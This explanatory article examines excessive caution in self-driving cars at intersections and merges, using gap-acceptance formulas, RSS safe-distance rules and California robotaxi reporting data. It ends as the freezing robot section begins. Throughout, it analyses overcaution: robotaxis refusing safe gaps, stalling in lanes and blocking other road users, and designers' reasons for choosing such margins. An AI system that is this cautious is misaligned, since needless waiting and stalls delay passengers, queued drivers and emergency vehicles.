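# Excessive caution in self-driving cars at intersections and merges

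## How a self-driving car decides to go, and what counts as too cautious

A self-driving car is excessively cautious when it waits, yields or stops more than safety requires, and this makes things worse for its passengers or other road users. Usually they lose time, but a car stopped in the wrong place can also hold up a bus or a fire engine. The problem is most common at intersections and merges, where drivers share space and often have to work out among themselves who goes first.

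In a common case, a robotaxi (a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board) reaches an intersection where it needs to turn left. The light is green, but there is no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic, so the left turn is unprotected. Oncoming cars arrive in ones and twos. A gap of six or seven seconds opens between two of them, but the robotaxi stays where it is. At the next gap, it creeps forward a little and stops again. Then the light turns red. The five cars behind it, two of which weren't turning, have all lost a full signal cycle. On the next green, the robotaxi turns without difficulty.

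The drivers in the queue would call that too cautious, but they may not have seen the far crosswalk, where a pedestrian could have been standing half off the kerb. One refused gap proves little, because the decision has to be judged by what the car could know at the time, not by what happened afterwards. A pattern is better evidence. If attentive human drivers regularly and safely take gaps at that corner that the car regularly refuses, the extra waiting probably adds little safety. This comparison is still imperfect, since human drivers sometimes crash when taking such gaps.

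### From sensors to a decision

In the textbook design, a self-driving car's software runs through perception, prediction and planning many times a second.

Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the things around the car, each with a position, size, speed and type. It also reads the traffic lights and places the car on a map. All of these estimates have some error. An oncoming van might be going 30 or 35 miles an hour, and a motorcycle hidden behind the van is not on the list.

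The prediction step estimates where each moving thing on the list could be over the next several seconds. There is usually more than one possibility. The van will probably go straight, but it might slow down to turn or speed up to beat the light.

The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. A typical planner generates many possible movements, rejects any that would break a traffic rule or bring the car too close to somebody's predicted position, and scores the rest for progress, comfort and remaining risk. The car follows the best-scoring movement for a fraction of a second, then the planner repeats the process with new data.

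The planner decides whether to go or wait, but rarely through a single yes-or-no choice. It repeatedly compares candidate plans, one of which is to stay still. At a left turn, waiting is nearly always possible and nearly always looks safe, so the car goes only if the planner rates turning higher. Each planning cycle adds only a fraction of a second of delay, but a car can lose a whole minute through hundreds of choices that each looked sensible. The cause may also lie in an earlier stage. An imprecise speed estimate, a prediction that allows for too many possible movements by another vehicle, and a planner with large safety margins can all keep the car stopped, and a bystander cannot tell which is responsible. Some newer systems merge the stages into one trained neural network, which still has to choose between going and waiting but makes the cause of a delay harder to trace.

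When the software cannot interpret a scene, it can send questions to remote assistance staff, who answer them or suggest a path, usually without steering the car. *Fleet response* (2024), by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, gives the example of oddly placed cones at a construction site, where the car asks a worker watching its camera feeds which lane the cones close. The car stays in control throughout and may reject the advice. It also keeps assessing the scene while it waits, so it sometimes moves off before it gets an answer.

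If the car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Ideally it pulls over out of traffic, but as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) acknowledges, it sometimes stops in an active travel lane, where the risk is minimal mainly for the passenger.

### Why intersections and merges are hard

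On an open road, lane markings keep traffic apart, and a car can do well by staying in its lane and leaving room ahead. At an intersection, paths cross and people have to take turns using the same space. Traffic law sets the order in some cases. At a four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first, but when two arrive almost together, the drivers work out the order by waving, flashing their headlights or creeping forward. A driver merging onto a busy road often needs someone in the main lane to slow down, and finds out whether they will by starting to move over.

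In these cases, a usable gap may not open until someone starts to move. A car that holds out for a gap it is sure of may wait a long time, because other drivers take its stillness as permission to go. It also has no driver to nod or make eye contact.

A car stopped at an intersection or merge delays many people besides its passengers. In a lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour, 20 more arrive during a two-minute stop. If the car stops in the middle of an intersection, it can also hold up the cross street. A long enough queue reaches back to the previous set of lights.

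### Slow turns, stalls and breakdowns

News reports and complaints tend to group three different kinds of event together. The first is a slow manoeuvre that succeeds, like the left turn on the second green, where the car needed no help and lost a minute or so. The second is a stall caused by uncertainty. A stall is a stop in a traffic lane or intersection that the car does not end by itself within a reasonable time. In this case the car is in working order, but its software finds no acceptable move. The third is a stop with some other cause, such as a breakdown, a flat battery or a closed road. For example, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and those stops were unrelated to how the cars choose gaps.

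The distinction matters because a bolder planner might fix the slow turn but wouldn't help with the flat battery. Real incidents can be hard to classify, however. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that several cars run by Zoox, another robotaxi company, got stuck in a part of Las Vegas blocked by police activity. The police caused the obstruction, but the cars then took about ten minutes to get clear, even with help from remote assistants.

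Official counts classify stops differently. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger service, defines a "stoppage event" as a stop that lasts a set time and in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. The threshold is 30 seconds for the fleet-wide totals that operators report and two minutes for a detailed report on an individual event, which includes whether the car blocked an intersection, a bike lane or a fire engine. The clock starts when the car first stops, even if it stopped for a red light. Outside assistance covers anything from a remote worker's answer to a tow truck.

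Waymo, Zoox and Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, wanted to report only the stopped cars that staff had to retrieve from the street. San Francisco argued that even a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful. The California Public Utilities Commission chose a definition between the two. It counts a stop whether the cause is a dead battery or planning software that can't find a way to proceed, but excludes cars waiting at a light or yielding to another road user.

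The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the vehicles themselves, has a narrower category. Its April 2026 rules define a "vehicle immobilization" as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the driverless car or drive it, on the spot or remotely (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). A stall that ends with a remote worker's advice doesn't count. The same rules replaced reports of every switch out of self-driving mode during testing with reports of system failures. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, this change keeps "conservative safety practices" out of the data. That is a reasonable way to find faulty cars, but it also means that the robotaxi at the left turn, which held up five drivers and then went on its way, appears in none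 of these counts.

### Why designers choose caution

The planner's choice at the left turn comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that turning now ends in a crash, *C* the cost of that crash and *D* the cost of waiting for the next opportunity. Turning now is the better choice only if

*p* × *C* < *D*.

If a designer considers a crash as bad as a million such waits, the car should turn only when *p* is below one in a million. (The million is an illustration; companies do not publish their weights.) The software must also be able to determine that *p* is that low. It often can't when its view is poor or an oncoming driver is erratic, so the car waits.

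The logic is broadly sound, but it has two weaknesses. *D* is easy to set too low, because most of the people delayed are in the queue behind the car and are not the operator's customers. The comparison also leaves out the danger of waiting, even though a car that stops where nobody expects it to may get hit from behind.

Companies also have a reason to make their cars cautious because they can be blamed for collisions. After an ordinary collision, investigators can divide the fault among drivers. A robotaxi has no driver, so the company bears the car's share of the fault. California police can now also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a robotaxi commits a traffic violation.

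The two kinds of failure had very different consequences for Cruise. In August 2023, after its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck, the company agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. That October, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked the permit, Cruise never regained permission to run without a human driver, and its robotaxi service ended. The comparison is imperfect because the revocation followed claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash to officials, as the California State Assembly paper records. Still, other operators could hardly miss that Cruise's service had continued after the earlier failures and ended after the pedestrian was dragged.

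Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers two recalls that Waymo issued in November 2026. Both concerned cars that went where or when they should not have.

### The crash record

Waymo's cautious cars have a very good crash record. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

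Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles on crossing or turning paths, 96% fewer than the expected 404. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell much less, by 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. Those crashes are the first place to look for evidence that hesitant driving invites rear-end collisions, but the totals don't show which vehicle hit the other, so they can't establish this on their own.

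The main limitation is that the comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) make a related point, that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports required by federal rules and methods published in peer-reviewed journals. To account for crashes that nobody reports to the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that may not fit every city.

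A more important limitation for judging caution is that the comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. It leaves out, for example, a crash in which a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits somebody else. The figures also don't isolate the effect of caution. Because a self-driving car has no human driver who might be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, it would presumably crash less than the average driver even if it accepted ordinary gaps in traffic.

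### A growing fleet

Rivers (2026) noted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's entire fleet. In February, the company had said it had 3,000 vehicles. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company's target was 20,000 by the end of 2027.

More self-driving cars mean more stops unless the rate of stops falls, and it has not fallen recently. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state filings for the third quarter of 2026 to count 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. That is around 1,760 a day in California, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help has been growing in step with the driving. The total counts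 short pauses and long blockages alike, which makes it a poor measure of disruption.

Large fleets face a further difficulty because their cars run much the same software, so a situation that is hard for one car is likely to be hard for others nearby. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any one time for those 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work when cars run into trouble at different times, but many did so at once when a blackout darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025.

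## Choosing a gap in traffic at intersections and merges

A driver crossing or joining a stream of traffic has to choose a space between two vehicles. Traffic engineers call this decision gap acceptance, and they were calculating the delays it causes as early as the 1930s. Their formulas describe human drivers but work just as well for a robotaxi. They show how many seconds of delay a cautious choice of gap adds, which depends heavily on how busy the road is.

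### Critical gaps and follow-up times

A driver waiting at a stop sign on a side road goes if the time until the next vehicle arrives on the main road is at least as long as their critical gap, the shortest gap they will accept. If the time is shorter, they let the vehicle pass and look at the gap behind it. When a gap is long, the second car in the queue can follow, and perhaps a third. The follow-up time is the time between two queued vehicles that enter the same gap one after the other.

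Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, a chapter of a US Federal Highway Administration monograph on traffic flow, give an example in which 20 cars are waiting when a 40-second gap opens, and 17 of them enter it, on average 2.33 seconds apart. Engineers measure a gap from the moment one main-road vehicle passes to the moment the next one does, so it includes the fraction of a second a vehicle takes to go by.

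The usual US source for typical values is the Highway Capacity Manual, which engineers use to estimate how much traffic a road can carry. At stop signs, its critical gaps run from 4.1 to 7.3 seconds. *Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time*, a chapter from a 1990s field study for the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program, recommends similar figures for cars:

| Movement | Critical gap, two-lane main road (s) | Critical gap, four-lane main road (s) | Follow-up time (s) |
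|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn off the main road | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Right turn from the side road | 6.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Straight across the main road | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Left turn from the side road | 7.1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The left turn off the main road needs the least time, presumably because the driver only has to clear the oncoming lanes. A driver turning left out of a side road has to cross one stream of traffic and join another. At a four-way junction, this turn also has the lowest priority, according to *Unsignalized Intersections*, an online guide to the manual's method.

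For an unprotected left turn at a traffic light, the manual gives a separate critical gap of 4.5 seconds and a follow-up time of 2.5 seconds. In *Gap Acceptance parameters (critical and follow-up headway)*, Ryus (2020) told a fellow engineer that these values have not changed since 1985 and probably come from research published in 1977. The robotaxi in the earlier example did not take a gap of six or seven seconds, which is 1.5 to 2.5 seconds longer than the gap the manual's typical driver would accept.

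These figures are averages, and nobody can observe a critical gap directly. If a driver rejects a five-second gap and then accepts a nine-second one, an observer knows only that the driver's critical gap is between the two. Researchers estimate the average from many such pairs, and many competent drivers have critical gaps above or below it.

Trucks and hills lengthen the critical gap, which also varies by location. *Recommended Computational Procedures*, from the same field study, calculates an average critical gap of 8.0 seconds for a left turn out of a T-junction onto a four-lane road, up a 4% slope, with heavy vehicles making up a fifth of the turning traffic. Rahman, Moomen and Junaed (2025), in *Estimating HCM Default Parameters for Louisiana*, filmed traffic at 26 stop-controlled intersections, most of them on quiet side roads. They estimated average critical gaps of 7.1 to 10.1 seconds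 and follow-up times of around six seconds, well above the manual's values. Whether an eight-second threshold is too cautious could therefore depend on the intersection.

People also become less choosy as they wait. At two intersections in the 1990s study, the critical gap fell as the average delay rose. The effect of repeated refusals looks smaller in the Louisiana data. For right-turning drivers, each refused gap was associated with a critical gap about 0.08 seconds shorter, which adds up to less than a second over ten refusals. Drivers going straight across showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. A planner with a fixed threshold would keep refusing the same size of gap however long the car waited.

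### What a longer margin costs

In the simplest model, main-road vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of *q* per second. This rate includes all traffic the driver must yield to, in both directions if necessary. The chance that a given gap is longer than the critical gap *tc* is e^(−*q*·*tc*), where e is about 2.718.

At 900 vehicles an hour, *q* is 0.25. A driver with a critical gap of 6.5 seconds can use about one gap in five, so on average they refuse about four before one is long enough. The refused gaps are the short ones, averaging 2.4 seconds, and together they add up to a wait of 9.8 seconds. The same reasoning gives a general formula for *d*, the average wait of the first car in line:

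*d* = (e^(*q*·*tc*) − *q*·*tc* − 1) / *q*

With a critical gap of 4.5 seconds, for example, *q*·*tc* is 1.125 and e^1.125 is 3.08, so the wait is (3.08 − 1.125 − 1) / 0.25, or 3.8 seconds. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds and traffic levels gives these average waits:

| Vehicles per hour on the main road | Critical gap 4.5 s | Critical gap 6.5 s | Critical gap 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
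| 300 | 1.0 s | 2.1 s | 3.4 s |
| 900 | 3.8 s | 9.8 s | 17.6 s |
| 1,500 | 9 s | 27 s | 57 s |

Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 8 seconds adds less than two and a half seconds to a passenger's trip on the quiet road, which hardly anyone would notice, but it adds 48 seconds on the busy road.

The steepness follows from the formula. As the critical gap grows, the wait grows at a rate of e^(*q*·*tc*) − 1, which is also the average number of gaps the driver is already refusing. At 1,500 vehicles an hour and a critical gap of 6.5 seconds, that number is 14, so adding a tenth of a second to the margin lengthens the wait by about 1.4 seconds. The rate keeps rising as the margin grows.

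When a planner decides whether to enter a gap, it weighs the risk of going against the delay of waiting for the next one. The next gap is a few seconds away on a quiet road, but it may be most of a minute away on a busy one. A planner that applies the same penalty to every wait, however long, will pass up too many gaps on the busy road.

Road layout can save as much time as accepting shorter gaps. A median wide enough to stop in lets a driver cross one direction at a time, and *Recommended Computational Procedures* reduces the critical gap by one second for each half. With 450 vehicles an hour each way, a driver who needs a 6.5-second gap in both directions at once waits 9.8 seconds on average. A driver who can stop in the median needs a 5.5-second gap in each direction separately, and the two waits average less than five seconds in total.

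Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) describes residents of Chandler, Arizona, who were fed up with Waymo vans that hesitated at an unprotected left turn near the company's offices. Brad Templeton, the consultant who wrote the article, blamed excessive caution rather than poor sensors, because the vans' long-range lidar could see 200 metres or more. His argument is reasonable for city streets, because an oncoming car at 45 mph takes about ten seconds to cover 200 metres, so the van could confirm an eight-second gap with time to spare. At 65 mph the same distance takes under seven seconds, so a car that required an eight-second gap would need to see further.

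### How many cars get through

When the first car in a queue waits, the cars behind it have to wait too. Suppose every driver in the queue has a critical gap of 4.5 seconds and a follow-up time of 2.5 seconds. Four cars need 4.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 12 seconds, so four can enter in a 12-second gap. If the values are 6.5 and 3.5 seconds instead, two cars need 10 seconds and three need 13.5, so only two can enter in the same gap.

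Averaging over all the random gaps gives the capacity *c*, the largest number of cars per second that can leave the side road, with *tf* for the follow-up time:

*c* = *q*·e^(−*q*·*tc*) / (1 − e^(−*q*·*tf*))

With 900 vehicles an hour on the main road, the quicker drivers can make about 630 turns an hour and the slower ones about 300. If 400 cars an hour arrive to turn, the quicker drivers can keep up, but the slower ones fall behind by about 100 cars every hour.

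*Critical Gap and Follow-Up Time* found that the follow-up time is usually around 0.6 of the critical gap, so it is realistic to lengthen both together. The critical gap matters more, though. Raising it to 6.5 seconds with no change in follow-up time would cut capacity to about 380.

The figure of 300 applies to a queue of only cautious cars. A single cautious car among human drivers does much less harm. It takes roughly 12 seconds to pull out, compared with six for the others, so everyone behind it loses about six seconds, once.

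### Merging before the lane runs out

A driver merging onto a freeway has to judge two gaps at once. The lead gap and the lag gap are the times separating the merging car from the vehicles that will be ahead of it and behind it, respectively.

Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, set a minimum for each. The lead gap must give the merging car time to brake to a stop from its own speed *v*. The lag gap must give the driver behind time to react and then brake to a stop from the speed of the traffic, *V*. With *b* for the hardest possible braking and *τ* for the reaction time:

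lead gap = *v*/*b*

lag gap = *τ* + *V*/*b*

In the simulated example, traffic moves at 105 km/h (65 mph), drivers react in 1.5 seconds and vehicles can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The lag gap is 6.4 seconds, and the lead gap is 2.6 seconds for a car merging at 56 km/h (35 mph) or 4.9 seconds for one already moving at the speed of traffic. The total gap needed is therefore 9 to 11 seconds, which is strict compared with the six or seven seconds people accept when turning right out of a side road. If 1,360 vehicles an hour arrive at random in the lane, about one gap in 29 is long enough for the slower car and one in 69 for the faster one.

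A driver at a stop sign can keep waiting for a longer gap, but a driver on a ramp has to merge before the lane ends. In Tang and Hu's example, the merging lane is 150 metres long, and a car that enters it at 56 km/h and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared reaches the end in about seven seconds. Because the car is moving in the same direction as the traffic, fewer than one main-lane vehicle overtakes it in that time on average, so it may have only one or two gaps to choose from. If neither is long enough, the simulated car changes lanes at the end anyway, and Tang and Hu count that merge as crash risk.

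A car can merge early, at the first acceptable gap, or late, at the end of the lane. Early merging makes a gap easier to find, because a slower car needs a shorter lead gap. But the slow car holds up the vehicles behind it until it has picked up speed, and an empty stretch opens in front of it. With *a* for the car's acceleration, the time lost is

(*V* − *v*)² / (2*aV*).

A car that merges at 56 km/h uses up 1.6 seconds of the lane's time in this way, compared with 0.15 seconds at 90 km/h. Multiplying this time by the number of cars merging per second gives the share of the lane's capacity lost to merging. At 240 merges an hour, all at 56 km/h, the loss is about 11%. Tang and Hu checked the formula against recordings made on Interstate 80 in California in 2005. The formula gave 1,174 vehicles an hour, compared with an actual count of 1,120. A calculation that ignored the merging cars gave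 1,538.

Late merging avoids most of that loss, but a faster car needs a longer gap and has less road left to find it. Slowing down on the ramp to wait for a better gap is worse than merging early or late. A car that pulls out from a standstill at the end of the lane loses 7.3 seconds, so the lag gap must be longer than that for the next driver to avoid braking. Unlike at a stop sign, refusing one gap on a ramp can change how long the next one must be.

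Tang and Hu's own planner works backwards from the end of the lane, comparing merging at each point with continuing in the lane. In 1,000 simulated runs, with the planner set to minimise delay, the average delay was 120 vehicle-seconds for the planner, 131 for late merging and 141 for early merging. Their index of crash risk, which rises when a following vehicle is closing fast on a short gap, was 5.37 for the planner, 5.77 for late merging and 6.62 for early merging. The planner merged early when traffic was below 1,400 vehicles an hour and tended to merge later in heavier traffic.

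These margins deserve some caution because Tang and Hu had to rebuild the two rival strategies from published descriptions, and they simulated one automated car and a single freeway lane. The order of the results is more informative than their size. Early merging, which puts slow cars in front of fast ones, did worst on both safety and delay.

### Traffic with no gap to wait for

The formulas assume that vehicles on the main road arrive at random, which is clearly unrealistic. At 1,440 vehicles an hour, random arrivals would put two vehicles within a tenth of a second of each other 56 times an hour. This error is harmless because nobody would accept such a short gap anyway. Troutbeck and Brilon report that the simple formula gives quite realistic results for capacity because its errors largely cancel. It leaves out realistic spacing between vehicles, which raises capacity, and differences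 between drivers, which lower it.

The waiting times are less reliable in heavy traffic, where vehicles bunch up behind one another. Troutbeck and Brilon also give a delay formula for bunched traffic. For 1,500 vehicles an hour, two seconds apart within each bunch and with only 8% travelling freely, it gives an average wait of 59 seconds for a 6.5-second gap, compared with 27 seconds for random arrivals. The 8% is in line with the formula they quote for the share of free vehicles. Traffic lights also cause bunching, so the delay formulas fit a left turn on a green light only loosely. The tightly packed oncoming queue comes through first, and usable gaps appear after it has cleared, if the light is still green.

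In denser traffic there may be no acceptable gap. If a lane carries 1,800 evenly spaced vehicles an hour, one passes every two seconds, so a 6.5-second gap never occurs. The random model gives an average wait of 43 seconds for that gap at the same traffic volume.

Human drivers still manage to merge in dense traffic. In 15 minutes of the Interstate 80 recordings, 265 vehicles arrived in the lane next to the ramp, or one every 3.4 seconds on average, and another 192 arrived on the ramp. The ramp drivers merged at an average of about 24 km/h. They could do so because, in traffic this slow, the gap opens after the merge has begun, as drivers in the main lane slow down to keep a safe distance from the merging vehicle.

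According to *Unsignalized Intersections*, the gap acceptance method normally treats main-road drivers as unaffected by the people waiting to enter, and engineers have to modify it where that isn't true. The critical gap is also not a fixed property of the driver. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that drivers cutting in on highways accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of Waymo's cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven ones. They hypothesize that people have learned to expect cautious driving from the automated cars and so accept less room.

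A car that only waits for gaps cannot merge in this way. If its software predicts that the vehicle alongside will hold its speed whatever the car does, the planner will rate edging over as a near-collision and staying put as safe each time it recalculates.

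## Safety margins and predictions that make every move look unsafe

A planner that discards every movement that looks unsafe can be left with no option but to stay still. This may happen because its safety margins are wider than the gaps in ordinary traffic, or because its predictions of where other road users might go cover so much of the road that no clear path remains.

### A public formula for safe distances

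Robotaxi companies keep their safety margins private, but engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, have published rules for choosing them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents these rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as formulas for the distances a car must keep to avoid causing a crash under stated assumptions.

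RSS is an attempt to define mathematically the standard that the law applies to human drivers, which is only reasonable care. It does not guarantee that a car will never crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and the only sure protection, for human drivers too, is not to drive. RSS starts from five rules. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where its view is limited, and it should avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

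The best-known formula comes from the rule about the car in front. Suppose that car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too. The smallest distance that lets both cars stop without touching is

*d* = *vr*·*ρ* + ½·*a*·*ρ*² + (*vr* + *ρ*·*a*)² / (2·*bmin*) − *vf*² / (2·*bmax*)

where

- *vr* and *vf* are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
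- *ρ* is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *bmin* is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- *bmax* is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the required distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that responds in this way whenever the distance becomes too short will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not brake harder than *bmax* or roll backwards.

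Take two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a *bmax* of 8 metres per second squared. If *ρ* is 1 second, *a* is 3 and *bmin* is 4, the rear car covers 16.5 metres before it brakes and 40.5 metres while braking. The front car covers 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres, or 2.9 seconds of driving. If *ρ* is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 and *bmin* is 6, the safe distance is only 15 metres, or one second. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter most (all the settings are illustrations):

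| Assumptions | Safe distance | Time at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: *ρ* = 1 s, *a* = 3, *bmin* = 4 | 42.9 m | 2.9 s |
| Cautious, but *a* = 2 | 38.1 m | 2.5 s |
| Cautious, but *bmin* = 6 | 29.4 m | 2.0 s |
| Cautious, but *ρ* = 0.5 s | 27.8 m | 1.9 s |
| Permissive: all three changed | 15.0 m | 1.0 s |

Every row uses the same speeds and formula, but the cautious distance is nearly three times the permissive one. If every car were five metres long and kept exactly the required distance, a lane would carry about 1,130 vehicles an hour under the cautious assumptions and 2,700 under the permissive ones.

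The cautious distance also depends on the assumption about the front car. If *bmax* were infinite, the last term would vanish and the distance would grow to 57 metres. The car would then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, does not allow a normal flow of traffic.

### Right of way under RSS

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a very strict idea of careful driving, in which a driver may change lanes only when the gap is large enough for everyone else to continue uninterrupted. They reject it as over-cautious because it would lead the car to block traffic.

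When two routes cross or join, RSS gives one of them priority. A car on the priority route can drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before reaching the first car's path. A car without priority may enter if the approaching driver has enough room to brake behind it, even if entering forces that driver to slow down.

The same formula gives the room RSS requires when a car pulls out from a standstill. The car's speed is about zero, so the last term disappears. With traffic approaching at 15 metres per second, the next vehicle must be at least 57 metres away under the cautious assumptions and 29 metres under the permissive ones, or 3.8 and 1.9 seconds. Both are well below the typical critical gap of 6.2 seconds for a right turn out of a side road. The comparison is rough, because the critical gap starts when the previous vehicle passes and the turning car needs some of that time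 to pull out. But it suggests that even cautious RSS settings would let a car into gaps that many people refuse.

People presumably refuse some gaps that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would allow because they don't want to make a stranger brake hard. RSS is meant as an outer limit, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a comfortable planner to stay well inside it. So if a robotaxi waits far longer than people do at a stop sign, a rule like RSS is probably not the cause. The extra caution more likely comes from margins that its designers added on top of the rule, or from its predictions.

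Merging in moving traffic is harder, because the driver behind is usually human. A computer can respond faster than a person, so RSS allows different settings for each. A self-driving car that follows others under the permissive assumptions may still have to use the cautious ones for the driver it merges in front of. At 15 metres per second, it would need 15 metres ahead, 43 metres behind and room for itself, which makes a gap of about 63 metres, or 4.2 seconds.

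Having priority does not by itself entitle a car to go. If another vehicle is stuck in the intersection when the light turns green, a car with enough room to stop has to brake for it. This isn't excessive caution, though it may look like hesitation to a driver three cars back.

### Whether RSS avoids excessive caution

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that RSS leads to agile driving. They argue that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic, limiting how many self-driving cars the roads could take. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up that extends RSS to driver-assistance systems, repeats the claim, and its subtitle offers a way to eliminate accidents "without compromising traffic throughput".

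The formula can produce short following distances only with permissive settings, and the proof of safety holds only while other drivers behave as those settings assume. If *bmax* is 8 and the car in front brakes at 9, the guarantee no longer holds. Raising *bmax* covers more drivers but lengthens every following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to settle the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the settings as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" that developers can tune to local expectations. The claim that RSS avoids over-caution therefore depends on someone choosing good values.

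These settings are hard to choose outside a worked example. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) reports on a joint project to check RSS from outside, when Mobileye was already using the rules in its test fleet. It mainly found that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without making the rules too restrictive. For example, a car using the permissive settings above may be unable to detect whether the road is slippery. If it has to allow for braking at 4 instead of 6 metres per second squared, its following distance grows from 15 to 26 metres. Uncertainty about another car's speed or brakes has the same effect, because the guarantee holds only if the car assumes the worse value each time.

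One response is to estimate the settings from how drivers behave. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic movements, uses a fixed response time of 0.8 seconds on highways but infers braking and acceleration limits from the recorded movements of surrounding vehicles. This should remove margins that guard against things drivers rarely do. It also weakens the guarantee, since a driver in an emergency may brake harder than anyone in the recordings. The claim about traffic flow still rests mostly on reasoning of this kind, with few measurements from real streets.

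### Caution about what the car cannot see

A self-driving car also has to allow for road users it cannot see. Suppose it is waiting to pull out of a side road, and a parked van hides part of the main road. If it assumes that a hidden car could be approaching at any speed, it can never go, because a fast enough car could always arrive from out of view before the turn is complete.

RSS avoids this problem by letting the car assume that hidden traffic does not exceed a set speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The car must then approach slowly enough to be safe from any hidden traffic moving within that limit, creeping forward until it can see far enough.

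The creeping can take a while because most of the view opens up at the very end. Suppose the corner of the van is 5 metres to the left of the car's sensor, and the middle of the nearest lane is 2 metres beyond the line of the van's outer edge. When the sensor is *y* metres short of that line, its view reaches 5 × (1 + 2/*y*) metres along the lane. That is 10 metres from 2 metres back, 25 metres from half a metre back and 55 metres from 20 centimetres back.

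Under the permissive assumptions, the car needs to see 29 metres to pull out in front of traffic at 15 metres per second, and it gets that view from about 40 centimetres back. The cautious assumptions require 57 metres, so it has to creep forward about another 20 centimetres. If it also allows for hidden cars at 20 metres per second (45 mph), it needs 88 metres and must creep further. By then, if the sensor is on the roof, the front of the car is well out in the road. Drivers on the main road see a car that keeps edging out and stopping, and they cannot tell that it is trying to see past a van.

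Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat pedestrians in much the same way. A pedestrian on a residential street could step in any direction, but with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, they would cover only half a metre before stopping. A car therefore needs to keep that half metre clear, in addition to its own stopping distance. If a pedestrian is waiting on the sidewalk at a red signal, a car with a green light can drive past at normal speed. If its planner treated every pedestrian as about to run into the road, the car would have to drive very slowly down any busy street.

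Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sometimes knowingly give up some protection in RSS to keep traffic flowing. A car following another on a highway cannot see whether a stopped vehicle lies beyond it. If the car in front swerves away at the last moment, the follower may not be able to stop. At 30 metres per second, with braking at 10 metres per second squared, guarding against this would take a 45-metre gap, or 1.5 seconds. The researchers observe that people commonly drive much closer than that, and they let the follower assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead. They concede that a crash could therefore happen with nobody clearly responsible.

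### The freezing robot problem

Even with modest safety margins, a car can stop because its predictions of others' movements leave no path that looks safe. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described it in 2010 for robots moving through crowds, and Trautman analyzed it in detail in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013).

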